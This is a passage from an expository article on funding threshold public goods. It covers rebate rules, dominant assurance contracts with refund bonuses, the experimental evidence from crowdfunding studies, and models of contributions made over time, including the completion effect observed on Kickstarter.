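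An organiser gains little from hitting the target exactly, because falling a dollar short loses the project while going a dollar over does little harm. Later researchers disagree about whether Marks and Croson found that rebates increased contributions. Rondeau and colleagues report that both the proportional and utilisation rebates did. Li and colleagues report an increase only for the utilisation rebate, with no significant difference between the other two rules. They add that Gailmard and Palfrey found higher contributions with a proportional rebate when people did not know one another's values. A rebate is probably more useful in that case, because people who know less about the others have more reason to fear paying too much.

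Li and colleagues compared four rules in an experiment with 226 students in groups of about nine. Each student knew only what the good was worth to him, and nobody knew the target, which was 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the group's expected total value. Most versions ran for 15 rounds, and students changed groups each time. When the target was 60 per cent, groups reached it 60.7 per cent of the time with the price cap, 48.3 per cent with a proportional rebate and 42.9 per cent with no rebate. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. At the other two targets the three rules did about equally well, presumably because 30 per cent was easy to reach and 90 per cent very hard.

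The uniform price auction raised the most in pledges. At the 60 per cent target, students pledged 87.9 per cent of their total value, compared with 63 per cent under the price cap and 58.1 per cent with no rebate. But the auction had the lowest success rate at every target, because many groups pledged enough money in the wrong pattern, like the ten people in the table. Li (2015), in *Private Provision of Public Goods*, extended the work to groups whose members knew one another's values, and the price cap again generally did better than the proportional rebate and no rebate. He also proved that, when values are private, both price rules have equilibria with higher contributions than the other two rules can support.

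Under a utilisation rebate, contributions above the target buy more of the good. In the experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, each token above the target still brought every member 0.3 tokens, so its contributor lost a net 0.7. The rule suits a good that can be expanded gradually, such as a tree-planting scheme. If the good comes only in whole units, each unit has its own threshold, and the leftover money may be too little for another one. Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee, in *Voluntary provision of public goods*, tested the theory for several units in the laboratory and found that groups did not consistently reach the efficient outcome.

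### Whether pledges show what people value

If everyone pledged exactly what a good was worth to them, the total would show whether the good was worth building at any given cost. Economists call this demand revelation. A town council could use it to decide whether to build a park.

With a refund and a proportional rebate, the class of fifty at Cornell pledged close to its total value, at 107.1 per cent. Rondeau and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three groups of 45 students from a natural resources course. The good was worth between $1.50 and $4.50 to each student, and each had $6 to pledge from. Students in one group knew both the target and the number of people, and those in the other two knew only one or the other. The groups pledged 96.3, 95.2 and 112.6 per cent of their total value, and the differences between them were not significant.

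These totals are accurate largely because students who pledged well above what the good was worth to them offset others who pledged well below. In the group that knew everything, the median student pledged 86 per cent of his value. In the original class, about a quarter of the students seem to have pledged all the money they had. Rondeau and colleagues suggest that some may have thought, wrongly, that the refund and the rebate together guaranteed them against loss. We do not know whether such errors would cancel out in a real town. The experiments also do not show how much the rebate contributed, since every group had one. Rondeau and colleagues gave most of the credit to the size of the group.

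Spencer, Swallow and colleagues (2008), in *Rebate Rules in Threshold Public Good Provision*, compared six rebate rules. One was the proportional rebate. Three were versions of winner-takes-all, in which a person's chance of winning depended on the size of their pledge, was equal among those who had pledged, or was equal among all members of the group. The other two were lotteries in which the prize was the full return of a winner's own contribution, with the chance of winning either equal or proportional to the pledge.

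Total pledges nearly equalled total value under three rules: the proportional rebate, winner-takes-all with equal chances for the whole group, and the full-return lottery with equal chances. Under the other three, total pledges exceeded total value by more than 30 per cent. Those three rules let people improve their chance of a prize by pledging, or by pledging more, so some of the money was probably pledged in the hope of winning. The proportional rebate was the only rule that also brought individual pledges into line with individual values.

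This is the best evidence for the proportional rebate as a measure of what people want, but it may depend on people playing only once. When Li and colleagues ran repeated rounds, students with a proportional rebate pledged about 40 per cent of their value when the target was 30 per cent of it, and 78 per cent when the target was 90 per cent. Nobody told them the target, but after each round they learned whether the group had succeeded and how much they got back, and their pledges moved towards it. People who find that they can get the good for less will pledge less, so their pledges become a better measure of its cost than of its value to them.

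### Why no rule wins on every count

Truthful pledging is not an equilibrium when a good is worth more than it costs. The ten neighbours would offer $1,000 for their $800 good if they pledged truthfully, but in equilibrium they offer only $800, so their pledges don't show the other $200 of value. Although the no-rebate rule produced equilibria most often in Marks and Croson's experiment, it is therefore a poor way to find out what people value. The 34 per cent figure supports the theory but is not much help to a council.

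Raising more money can also conflict with measuring value. Suppose a lottery led the neighbours to pledge 30 per cent more than the good is worth to them, as groups did in the experiment by Spencer and colleagues. They would pledge $1,300 for a good worth $1,000, and would go ahead with the project even if it cost $1,250, for a collective loss of $250. A fundraiser who is sure that the hospital wing is worth building might accept this risk, but a council using the campaign to find out whether to build it should not. Even if an organiser wants only to reach a given target, the money pledged is a misleading guide, as the uniform price auction shows.

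### Fair shares of the excess

People may also care whether a rebate is fair. In *Designing Rebate Rules in Public Goods Provision*, Rouault and Zoroğlu (2025) list properties that a good rule should have and prove which of them can hold together. They treat pledges as given, so they study how to divide an excess but not how people would respond to the rule.

No rebate rule can have both of two properties that each seem reasonable. The first is equal treatment, meaning that people who pledge the same amount get the same rebate. The second protects generous pledgers. If someone already pledges at least the average cost per person and then pledges more, they should get the whole increase back, unless the extra money pays for a larger version of the project.

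A rebate rule cannot always both protect a contributor who raises his pledge and treat equal pledges equally. Suppose three neighbours want a good that costs $120, and they pledge $80, $40 and nothing, which exactly covers the cost. If the second neighbour raises his pledge to $80, there is an excess of $40. The organiser must return all of it to him so that he doesn't pay more for having raised his pledge. But the first neighbour has also pledged $80, so under equal treatment each of them should get $20.

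Rouault and Zoroğlu also consider what happens when more people join. They want anyone who was due a rebate to still be due one, so that existing contributors have no reason to resent newcomers. No rule can guarantee this and also return some money whenever there is an excess. Suppose two towns each raise $360 for a $300 swimming pool, but together they can afford a better pool that costs exactly $720, which leaves nothing to return. Among rules that treat equal pledges equally, the only one that guarantees existing contributors keep their rebates is the rule that never returns anything.

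They therefore relax the properties and propose a compromise. People who pledged more than the average cost share the excess in proportion to how much they pledged above that average, and the rest get nothing back. In the earlier example the average cost is $30, and six people pledged a total of $96 above it. There is $60 to return, so they get back 62.5 cents for each dollar above $30. The person who pledged $66 receives $22.50, and those who pledged $36 receive $3.75 each. If someone who pledged $36 had pledged a dollar more, he would have got back about 65 cents of it, compared with about 25 cents under the proportional rebate.

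Rouault and Zoroğlu prove that this is the only rule that treats equal pledges equally, returns the whole excess, never cuts one person's rebate because another pledged more, and sufficiently protects people who raise their own pledges. The result is weaker than it sounds, because they define sufficient protection by the fraction of an extra dollar that their rule returns. The case for the rule depends more on whether it would raise contributions, which they leave to future experiments.

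The experiment by Li and colleagues provides some indirect evidence, since its price cap also returns money only to the larger pledgers. At the 60 per cent target, students who valued the good highly pledged more under the price cap than under a proportional rebate. Students with low values, who could expect nothing back, pledged 63.7 per cent of their value, almost the same as the 63.2 per cent that such students pledged with no rebate.

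## Paying contributors when the campaign fails

With a refund alone, pledgers neither lose nor gain if the campaign fails. A refund bonus pays them something extra. Tabarrok called his 1998 version a dominant assurance contract because, in its simplest form, each person does better by pledging than by refusing, whatever everyone else does.

### How the contract works

An entrepreneur offers the same contract to each of N people. It consists of three numbers, K, S and F:

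- If at least K people accept, each of them pays S and the entrepreneur provides the good.
- If fewer than K people accept, the entrepreneur pays each of them the bonus, F.

People who refuse never pay and never receive a bonus, but they can still use the good if the entrepreneur provides it.

Suppose the entrepreneur offers this contract to the ten neighbours for a good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of them. He requires all ten to accept, charges each $90 and promises a $5 bonus to those who accept if the campaign fails. The table shows what one neighbour gains.

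| His choice | At least one other neighbour refuses | All nine others accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $5 | $10 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Accepting is better for a contributor in both columns, so he doesn't need to predict what the others will do. All ten accept, and the entrepreneur builds the good, keeps $100 and pays no bonuses.

Without the $5, both entries in the left-hand column would be zero. A neighbour who expected someone to refuse would have no reason to accept, and if accepting meant a walk to the town hall, he would stay at home. The others, expecting this, would stay at home too. Tabarrok regards this self-fulfilling pessimism as the weakness of the ordinary assurance contract. With the bonus, a neighbour who expects failure accepts in order to collect the $5. The bonus only needs to be large enough to make the walk worthwhile. Tabarrok compares it to deposit insurance, which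 can prevent a bank run simply because depositors know they would get their money back.

The entrepreneur earns the most by requiring everyone to accept and charging just under $100, which gives him almost all of the $200 net value. He therefore makes the offer only if the good is worth more than it costs. Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to push the price down towards $80.

### When some people can stay out

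This proof assumes that the entrepreneur knows what the good is worth to everyone and that they all value it equally. In a real town, someone won't accept because he dislikes the project or never opened the letter, and the entrepreneur will owe bonuses to everyone who did. The entrepreneur will probably want to require fewer people than he asks.

Accepting is then no longer dominant, because a person who refuses gets the good for free once enough others have accepted. Tabarrok notes an exception for goods that the entrepreneur can deny to non-payers, such as a bridge with a gate. Anyone who refuses then gets nothing, so accepting is dominant however many people the entrepreneur requires to accept.

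The bonus still helps when free riding is possible. In the earlier example, ten people each valued a good at $100, and providing it took six pledges of $60. Without a bonus, there were 386 equilibria in which four or fewer people pledged. If the organiser pays each pledger $10 when the campaign fails, anyone not pledging in those cases would gain $10 by pledging, so none of the 386 is still an equilibrium. The only remaining equilibria in which nobody randomises have exactly six pledges.

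But strangers still can't tell which six of them should pledge, so the symmetric mixed equilibrium is again the more realistic guide. The earlier calculation changes in only one place, because a person who pledges now gains $10 instead of nothing when four or fewer of the other nine do. He is indifferent when

10 × Pr(four or fewer) + 40 × Pr(exactly five) = 60 × Pr(six or more).

With x again standing for the odds p/(1 − p), this becomes

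1 + 9x + 36x² + 84x³ + 126x⁴ + 504x⁵ = 504x⁶ + 216x⁷ + 54x⁸ + 6x⁹.

At even odds (x = 1), the left side is 760 and the right side is 780, so the solution is slightly below 1, at x ≈ 0.987. This gives p ≈ 0.497, compared with 0.42 without the bonus. The probability of success, calculated as before, is 0.497 × 0.492 + 0.503 × 0.248, or about 0.37.

The bonus therefore raises the success rate from about 20 to about 37 per cent. It costs the organiser about $25 per campaign on average and raises the expected net value of the project by about $106. A larger bonus of $40 would raise the success rate to about 55 per cent, but would cost the organiser about $77 per campaign on average.

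Larger groups gain more from the bonus. When 60 of 100 people must pledge, the group succeeds less than once in 100,000 attempts without a bonus and about one time in five with a $10 bonus. In a large group, a person is so unlikely to be pivotal that he has almost no selfish reason to pledge. The bonus gives him one that doesn't depend on being pivotal.

### A bonus in proportion to the pledge

In 2014 Robertas Zubrickas adapted the idea to campaigns in which people choose how much to give. If the campaign fails, each person gets back their pledge plus a fixed percentage of it. *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019) summarises his results.

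No total below the target can be an equilibrium, because someone could always add a little to his pledge and collect a larger bonus. The bonus also limits how unequally people can split the cost. Suppose the ten neighbours' pledges add up to exactly $800. A neighbour who has pledged g gains 100 − g. If he lowers his pledge by a cent, the campaign fails and he collects a bonus of almost r × g, where r is the bonus rate. He leaves his pledge alone only if 100 − g is at least r × g, so g can't be more than 100/(1 + r).

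At a rate of 10 per cent, nobody will pledge more than $90.91, which rules out the equilibrium in which eight neighbours pay $100 and two pay nothing. At 25 per cent the ceiling is $80, so all ten must pledge exactly $80. At 30 per cent it is $76.92, and the ten can't reach $800. They would rather miss the target and share almost $240 in bonuses than build a good that gives them a net value of $200. The group can therefore reach the target only if the total bonus, r × C, is no more than the good's net value, V − C, where V here is its value to the whole group.

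A bonus set exactly at this limit would determine who pays, which a refund alone can't do. But the organiser would need to know the group's total value precisely. If the estimate were too high, the bonus would give people a reason to let the campaign fail.

### Laboratory tests of the bonus

Cason and Zubrickas ran the first experiment on refund bonuses in 2017, in which all subjects pledged at the same time. According to their later paper, groups of ten without a bonus succeeded only 20 to 30 per cent of the time and did significantly worse than groups offered one. The bonuses were large, at 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the pledge, and success fell when the bonus was very high, as the theory predicts.

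Cason and Zubrickas then built a crowdfunding platform in a laboratory at Purdue University and recruited 120 students, who took part in groups of ten. Each campaign lasted two minutes and had a target of 300 experimental dollars. The good was worth between 20 and 100 experimental dollars to each student, who knew only their own value. Students could pledge as often as they liked but could not withdraw a pledge, and they could see the total rise.

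With only one campaign to support, the bonus made no reliable difference, and groups without one succeeded 58 per cent of the time. When students could choose between two, campaigns without a bonus succeeded 30 per cent of the time and those with a 20 per cent bonus about 60 per cent. Cason and Zubrickas suggest that having two campaigns made it harder for students to coordinate and easier for them to settle into giving little.

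Cason and colleagues used the same platform in 2021, always running two campaigns at once. They compared no bonus, a 20 per cent bonus on all pledges, and a 20 per cent bonus only on pledges from the first minute. They reasoned that an early bonus would bring money in sooner and cost less if the campaign failed.

| | No bonus | 20% bonus on all pledges | 20% bonus on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
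| Successful campaigns | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| Average shortfall when a campaign failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average total after one minute | 164 | 165 | 234 |
| Campaigns in which someone became pivotal | 65% | 94% | 89% |
| Median time at which this happened | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Average bonus cost per campaign | none | 21 | 13 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly, but the difference between their effects could be due to chance. When campaigns failed, 22 per cent of the students gave nothing if there was no bonus, compared with about 8 per cent if there was one. The bonus on all pledges also made earnings more equal, as expected if it rules out lopsided splits.

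Under that rule, however, students tended to wait until the last few seconds to pledge, when they had no time to correct a shortfall. The early bonus gave them a reason to pledge sooner. The timing of pledges affected success in these campaigns, although in theory it should not when pledges are refundable.

Cason and colleagues also tried five other designs, with only four groups in each. Success rates ranged from 48 to 63 per cent. The most successful design paid 6 experimental dollars to everyone who had pledged at least 30. A design with an early bonus of only 10 per cent succeeded 49 per cent of the time.

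The design may exaggerate the benefit of a bonus, because each campaign without one ran beside a campaign that offered one and may have lost supporters to it. In the 2019 experiment, when only one of two such campaigns succeeded, it was the one with the bonus in 44 of 57 cases. The 58 per cent success rate of lone campaigns without a bonus is also close to the 60.5 per cent in the table. However, Cason and Zubrickas cite experiments by other researchers in which groups did worse with several projects than with one, even when none offered a bonus. An experiment with two campaigns and no bonus on either would help to separate the explanations. The two studies also overlap, since 80 of the 280 students in the 2021 paper came from the earlier one.

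### Owners who refuse to sell

A developer who needs several neighbouring plots of land has a similar problem. He can make an offer that takes effect only if enough owners agree to sell, but each owner may hold out for a better price. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* summarises an experiment on this problem, which Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas published in the *Journal of Urban Economics* in 2026. Owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others did. Those who held out could earn more than those who sold, so each owner had a reason to hold out and let the others make the deal possible.

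By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 per cent, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often. Similarly, in the six-of-ten calculation, a modest rise in pledging almost doubles the success rate, because a few more acceptances can make a large difference near a threshold. The experiment also suggests that a bonus can help even when people who stay out do better than those who take part.

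### The bonus as a sign of quality

Backers often can't tell whether a project is good. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that an entrepreneur can help them judge by offering a bonus. A bonus costs less to an entrepreneur who expects to succeed, just as a warranty costs less to the maker of a reliable car.

They tested this with 168 Purdue students in an investment game where a project needed $1 from each of two investors. A good project returned $3 to each, and a bad one lost their money. Investors who kept their dollar could safely earn $1.50. If the project was bad, each investor had a one-in-four chance of finding out. Investors who had heard nothing could each expect at most $1.125 from the project, so without bonuses they should have kept their money, even though some projects were well worth funding.

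Entrepreneurs knew the quality of their own projects. In some sessions they could choose to offer a $1 bonus to anyone who invested alone, and in others a computer assigned the bonuses at random. When entrepreneurs could choose, they offered the bonus for 70 per cent of good projects and 31 per cent of bad ones. Good projects then received funding 45.9 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent under random bonuses. For bad projects the rates were 12.7 and 13.5 per cent. Random bonuses paid the same amount, so the difference must come mostly from what investors inferred from the offer.

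The signal is imperfect, as the theory predicts. If only good entrepreneurs offered bonuses, everyone would invest in projects with bonuses, and bad entrepreneurs would start offering them too.

### Who pays when a campaign fails

In the simplest model the entrepreneur never pays the bonus, but many campaigns failed in the laboratory, and he would have had to pay it. Cason and colleagues calculated whether he could afford to, assuming that he sets the target above his real cost and keeps the difference. If the good costs 250 and the target is 300, he would earn an average of 25.4 per campaign without a bonus, 17.0 with a bonus on all pledges and 31.8 with a bonus on early pledges. If the good costs 273, he would earn 15.4 without a bonus, 3.1 with a bonus on all pledges and 16.4 with a bonus on early pledges.

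They conclude that refund bonuses can pay for themselves. That conclusion is fair for the early bonus, although its advantage over no bonus is within the margin of error. The bonus on all pledges left the fundraiser worse off in both cases.

A crowdfunding platform could pay the bonuses instead and charge successful campaigns for them. Cason and Zubrickas estimate that a platform that now keeps 5 per cent of the money raised would need to charge another 6.2 per cent to cover a 10 per cent bonus, or another 10.5 per cent for a 20 per cent bonus. They also suggest that a donor could fund the bonuses.

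These sums depend on every project being worth funding. Both experiments were designed that way, with a good that cost 300 and had a total value to the group of at least 469. A real platform would also have to pay bonuses for projects that nobody wanted. It could attract fraud, since an organiser could launch a hopeless campaign and have his friends pledge to it for the bonus. An entrepreneur who pays the bonuses himself has no reason to commit this fraud, but his backers must trust him to have the money. Tabarrok compares this to lotteries, which also pay their winners after selling the tickets.

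### Pledging to collect the bonus

Some people might pledge only to get the bonus. A reader of *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem*, a post about these contracts on the forum LessWrong, expected such people to be upset if the campaign succeeded and they had to pay. He also thought they might try to sabotage the campaign.

In the theory, these pledges help make the contract work. In a discussion published as Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok explained that people keep signing up for the bonus until someone pushes the total over the threshold. Anyone who signs up only for the money also takes a risk. If the good is worthless to him and he must pledge $60 for a chance at a $10 bonus, as in the six-of-ten example, he gains on average only if the campaign is at least 86 per cent likely to fail. In the equilibrium calculated above, he would lose about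 $24 on average.

Someone who pledges only to collect the bonus for a failed campaign risks having to pay if it succeeds. He can reduce this risk by watching the total and pledging at the last moment, once failure looks almost certain. Limiting the bonus to early pledges makes this harder, because he has to commit before he knows how the campaign will end.

Sabotage is a more serious worry when the bonus grows with the pledge. With a 20 per cent bonus, someone who has pledged $90 towards a good worth $100 to him gains $10 if the campaign succeeds and $18 if it fails, so he has a reason to discourage other people from giving. Small bonuses limit this problem but do less to encourage pledges.

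### Not knowing what people want

Tabarrok also worked out what happens when each person knows only his own value for the good. Suppose 101 people each value a good at between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, the entrepreneur earns most by requiring 51 people to accept and setting terms that attract everyone who values it at $50 or more, such as a price of $50 and a bonus of about $50. The campaign then succeeds only half the time.

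By Tabarrok's formula, the entrepreneur would earn about $200 on average, although the good is worth about $5,050 to the group. With these terms he would lose money on any good that cost more than about $400. He could ask for more acceptances or a higher price for a more expensive good, but the campaign would then fail more often.

Tabarrok writes that the entrepreneur's expected profit grows in proportion to the size of the group. This seems to be a mistake, because the profit in his formula depends on the probability that exactly the required number of people accept, which shrinks as the group grows. A group four times as large would bring in only about twice the profit, so large groups whose members value the good very differently are less attractive to an entrepreneur than he suggests.

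The contract works much better when people's values are similar. In another of Tabarrok's examples, 100 people have values close to the average, so the entrepreneur can require all of them to accept and will usually succeed. An organiser who has surveyed a neighbourhood about a playground may be in a similar position. Tabarrok adds that a failed campaign shows who was willing to accept, which the entrepreneur could use to design a second offer. But people who foresee a second offer may respond differently to the first.

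The Foresight Institute discussion contrasts dominant assurance contracts with quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up small donations by an amount that depends heavily on how many people give. Quadratic funding can help discover which goods people want, but it needs outside money. Dominant assurance contracts are more useful when the organiser already knows what to build.

### From the laboratory to real campaigns

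All the Purdue experiments used students playing for small sums. In the two-minute campaigns, 50 experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so the target of 300 was worth $6, and a 20 per cent bonus on a pledge of 30 came to 12 cents. The students had little else to do for those two minutes, whereas most potential supporters of a real campaign never look at it. A bonus might attract their attention or make them suspicious, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

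Cason and colleagues defend their use of groups of ten by citing an experiment in which groups of that size had as much difficulty funding a public good as groups of 40 or 100. The experiment helps answer the question of size, but not those of attention or trust. In 2021 they called for field experiments in which organisers could choose whether to offer a bonus, and in 2024 they still described field studies as future work.

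Refund bonuses have had a few real uses. Cason and colleagues mention EnsureDone, a crowdfunding site that offers them and whose founders used one to raise money for the site itself. Próspera, a private city in Honduras, has used them to fund local public goods. These cases show that organisers can run such a contract, but they don't show how much the bonus helped, because there are no comparable campaigns without one.

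*The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* says these contracts are rare because producers don't know about them. Cason and colleagues also suspect unfamiliarity, and note that wheeled suitcases took years to catch on. This can't be the whole explanation, because they thank a co-founder of Kickstarter and one of its vice-presidents for comments in their 2021 paper, so at least one large platform knew about the idea.

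Cason and colleagues also suggest that entrepreneurs may be short of cash or unwilling to risk it before they have earned anything. Their experiment somewhat supports this. Entrepreneurs with good projects earned an average of $2.39 per round when they offered a bonus and $1.65 when they didn't, yet they declined to offer one 30 per cent of the time.

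## Contributing over time and the pull of a nearly met target

The students at Purdue could pledge at any moment and watch the total climb, as backers on a crowdfunding site can. In most of the theory so far, each person chooses once, without seeing what the others do. When people can contribute in steps, they can give a little, see who follows, and stop if no one does. Whether this helps a group depends largely on whether its members can get their money back.

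### Paying for a path in instalments

In *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991), partners take turns paying towards a project until it is finished. Contributions are sunk, meaning nobody gets them back even if the project is never finished. We can find the outcome of a small project by working backwards from its end.

Ann and Ben want to pave a path between their houses. Each values the finished path at $100. They take turns contributing, one turn a month, and a cost or benefit a month away counts for 90 per cent of what it would today. They also find one large payment slightly harder than several small ones, which settles ties but doesn't otherwise affect the arithmetic.

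Suppose it is Ann's turn and only $10 is missing. If she pays it, she gains $90. If she waits, the best outcome for her is that Ben finishes the path next month, which is also worth $90 to her today. So each of them will pay up to $10 to finish the path.

If more than $10 is missing, Ann does better to leave the last $10 to Ben. With $27.10 missing, she can pay $17.10 and have a finished path next month, which leaves her with 90 − 17.10, or $72.90. If she waits, Ben pays the $17.10 and she pays the last $10 a month later, which is worth 0.81 × 90, also $72.90. She will therefore pay no more than $17.10. Working backwards, the same comparison limits the earlier payments to $13.85, $11.22 and $9.09, each 81 per cent of the limit on the payment made after it.

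A $60 path would go like this:

| Month | Who pays | Payment | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ann | $7.83 | $52.17 |
| 1 | Ben | $11.22 | $40.95 |
| 2 | Ann | $13.85 | $27.10 |
| 3 | Ben | $17.10 | $10.00 |
| 4 | Ann | $10.00 | $0 |

They get their path four months late. After accounting for the delay, Ann gains about $40 and Ben about $43. Together they would have gained $140 if the path had been finished on the first day.

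A $120 path never gets started, although it is worth $200 to the two of them. However many instalments there are, they can't add up to more than 10 + 17.10/(1 − 0.81), which is $100. If Ann paid her half, $60, at once, the two of them would be at the start of the $60 path with Ben to move. That position is worth about $39 to her, less than the $60 she would have paid, and Ben has no reason to reward her for money she has already spent.

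Admati and Perry proved that the turn-taking game has only one course of play in which each partner chooses sensibly at every point, and that this course of play can leave worthwhile projects unfinished. A later analysis, *Noncooperative Dynamic Contribution to a Public Project*, similarly finds that groups that don't cooperate give up large projects worth completing and take too long over the ones they undertake.

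Admati and Perry then changed one rule, so that partners pay only if and when their commitments cover the whole project. The outcome of this subscription game is efficient. Ann can now offer $60 towards the $120 path without risking the money. Ben gains $40 by adding the other $60, and he would lose more from the delay than he could gain by holding out for a better split.

### When small steps build a large total

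Sunk contributions don't always lead to deadlock. Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that people may come to trust one another if they give repeatedly and see what others have given. In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, Marx and Matthews (2000) modeled contributors who may give any amount in every round but see only the group's total. If there are many rounds, the contributors have similar preferences, and they are patient or the rounds follow quickly, then the project is nearly completed in some equilibria.

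In the park example from the first section, each dollar spent is worth 12.5 cents to each of ten neighbours. Suppose that each of them also gains $7 when the park is finished. In a single round a neighbour will give at most $8, because he gets $1 of it back from the larger park and so bears a net cost of $7. The group can therefore finish a park that costs up to $80.

With two rounds, the neighbours can pay for a park that costs $183, and with three, one that costs $315. In the two-round case, if they each give $8 in the second round, each gets $10 from the larger park and $7 from finishing it, a net gain of $9. They can then each give up to $10.29 in the first round, which costs a neighbour $9 net. If he keeps his money in the first round, the others see that the gap is above $80, too large for one more round to close. They give nothing in the second round, so he loses the $9 he would have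 gained.

The scheme depends on the extra $7. Without it, nobody would give in the last round, so a neighbour would lose nothing by holding back in the first.

Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) tested these ideas in the laboratory. Groups gave more when they could contribute over several rounds than when they chose once. But the increase did not appear to depend on a jump in value at completion, or on whether members could respond to what the others had given. Several rounds may therefore help for reasons other than those the theory gives.

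### How one gift can encourage another

Kessing (2007), in *Strategic Complementarity in the Dynamic Private Provision of a Discrete Public Good*, found that contributions to a public good with a threshold are strategic complements, meaning that one person's gift raises other people's incentive to give. If the good can be provided in any amount, contributions are substitutes, so a gift makes others give less.

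Ann and Ben's path is an example of the first case. If a benefactor paid $32.90 towards the $60 path before they began contributing, only $27.10 would still be needed, and Ann's first payment would rise from $7.83 to $17.10. She would pay more because the path would be one month from completion instead of four.

This effect depends on how much each person minds waiting. *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good* extends the analysis to people who differ in patience, and finds that how they respond to one another depends heavily on the size of that difference.

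### Why the timing of refundable pledges should not matter

An ordinary crowdfunding campaign differs from Ann and Ben's path because backers pay only at the end, and only if the campaign succeeds, so an early pledge costs no more than a late one. Cason and colleagues argue that early pledges therefore don't have the kind of effect Kessing described. Their proposition is that all equilibria with a positive chance of success have the same chance of success, however quickly the pledges come in.

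The argument runs as follows. Someone who values the good at v has already pledged g and is deciding how much more, a, to add. He ends up with v − g − a if the campaign succeeds and nothing if it fails. Let P be the chance of success, and let f be the amount by which an extra dollar raises it. The extra dollar is worth f × (v − g − a) to him and costs him P on average, since he pays it only if the campaign succeeds. At his best choice the two are equal, so

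g + a = v − P/f.

A contributor's total pledge is the value he places on the good minus a margin, P/f, where P is the chance of success and f is the amount an extra dollar raises it. If P is 60 per cent and f is 2 percentage points, the margin is $30. Someone who values the good at $75 then ends up pledging $45, whether he has pledged $10 or $40 by the halfway point. His early pledge brings the target nearer, but it also reduces what he still has to gain, and the two effects cancel.

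If each of the n people pledges their value minus the same margin, the pledges reach the cost C when the values add up to at least C plus n times the margin. This condition doesn't depend on the amount raised by halfway. Cason and colleagues show that only one margin is consistent with this, so the chance of success is fixed too.

The proposition seems too strong, because people with different values need not have the same margin. Suppose two people each value a good at between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and the good costs $110. In one equilibrium, each pledges $55 if they value the good at $55 or more and nothing otherwise, and they succeed about 20 per cent of the time. In another, each person who values the good at $40 or more pledges $20 plus half of their value, and they succeed 18 per cent of the time. Both equilibria fit the assumptions, but their chances of success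 differ.

The gap between these two equilibria does not depend on timing, though, because in either one people could pledge early or late, in one payment or several, and reach the same total. So the narrower conclusion that early money does not change anyone's incentives directly, and has to work through what people believe, still seems right.

Cason and colleagues derive their result by assuming that people look only at the total, the time left, their own value and their own pledge. Real contributors may also hold back because others did so earlier. This makes sense with refundable pledges, because there are always equilibria in which everyone gives little, and a slow start may signal that the group is heading for one. In a review of laboratory public goods games, Thöni and Volk classed 62 per cent of contributors as conditional cooperators, people who give if others do.

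The Purdue experiment provides some evidence of this. Among campaigns without a bonus, those that succeeded had raised an average of 209 of the 300 experimental dollars by halfway, compared with 129 for those that failed. Students who saw little early giving were significantly less likely to pledge in the second half.

These comparisons don't show that early money caused success, because a group whose members valued the good more would probably both give earlier and succeed more often. The bonuses allow a slightly better test. The bonus on all pledges raised the success rate without raising the halfway total. The bonus on early pledges raised the halfway total a great deal, but its success rate was only a little higher than with the bonus on all pledges. Most of the improvement in the success rate therefore came without any extra early money.

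Time did matter once a campaign was close to its target. The campaign was about 8 per cent more likely to succeed for every 10 seconds earlier that some student became pivotal. From that point the group no longer needs to act together, but each student may wait for someone else to pay.

### The rush towards the target

Kuppuswamy and Bayus (2017), in *Does my contribution to your crowdfunding project matter?*, found that support for a Kickstarter project tends to rise as it approaches its goal and fall once it gets there. The rise is known as the completion effect. In a waiting game, by contrast, people should slow down near the target, each hoping that someone else will contribute the rest.

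They explain it by the impact people think their money will have. A $50 pledge covers half a per cent of a $10,000 target at the start of a campaign, but a quarter of the gap when only $200 is missing. An early pledge counts as much as a late one in the model, but the late one feels more decisive.

*Prosocial Goal Pursuit in Crowdfunding* (Dai and Zhang, 2019) follows the pattern most closely, using data collected every 30 minutes on 28,591 Kickstarter projects. Projects collected money faster just before they met the goal than just after. The paper argues that backers want to help creators reach their goals, as well as to get the product. Among 1,058 successful Kickstarter projects in another dataset, backers arrived in a burst during the few hours before a project reached its threshold. Support was also much higher in the few days before than in the few days after, and both patterns were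 stronger for projects that resembled public goods.

*Aiming for the Goal* (Deb, Öry and Williams, 2024) divides backers into buyers, who want the product, and a donor, who wants the project to succeed. Buyers face a coordination problem even with a refund if pledging means giving something up, such as the chance to buy another product. Suppose a lamp is worth $50 to a buyer and costs $40, and to pledge she must give up something worth $4 to her. She will pledge only if she thinks the campaign is more than 40 per cent likely to succeed.

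A donor can give her that confidence by adding money when the campaign lags. His gift brings the target closer and shows how much he wants the project to succeed, because someone who cared little would not spend the money. Buyers can infer that he will probably give again if needed. In the model, buyers and the donor prefer different equilibria, but all gain on average from his ability to send this signal as the campaign goes on. Deb and colleagues fitted the model to Kickstarter data and used it to estimate how much the signalling helps buyers coordinate.

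### Telling the explanations apart

Several explanations make the same prediction about contributions near the target. In an earlier version of their paper, Dai and Zhang (2018) noted that previous researchers had mostly pointed to herding, in which backers follow other backers, or to backers worrying less that the project would miss its goal. Better projects also tend to get closer to their targets and keep attracting money. The explanations differ more in what they predict once the target has been met.

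| Explanation | As the total nears the target | Once the target is met |
|---|---|---|
| Each pledge seems to have more impact | Pledges rise | Pledges fall |
| Backers want to help the creator reach the goal | Pledges rise | Pledges fall |
| The campaign looks more likely to succeed | Pledges rise | Pledges stay high |
| A large total looks like evidence of quality | Pledges rise | Pledges stay high |
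| Better projects get further | Projects nearer the target receive more | Pledges stay high |

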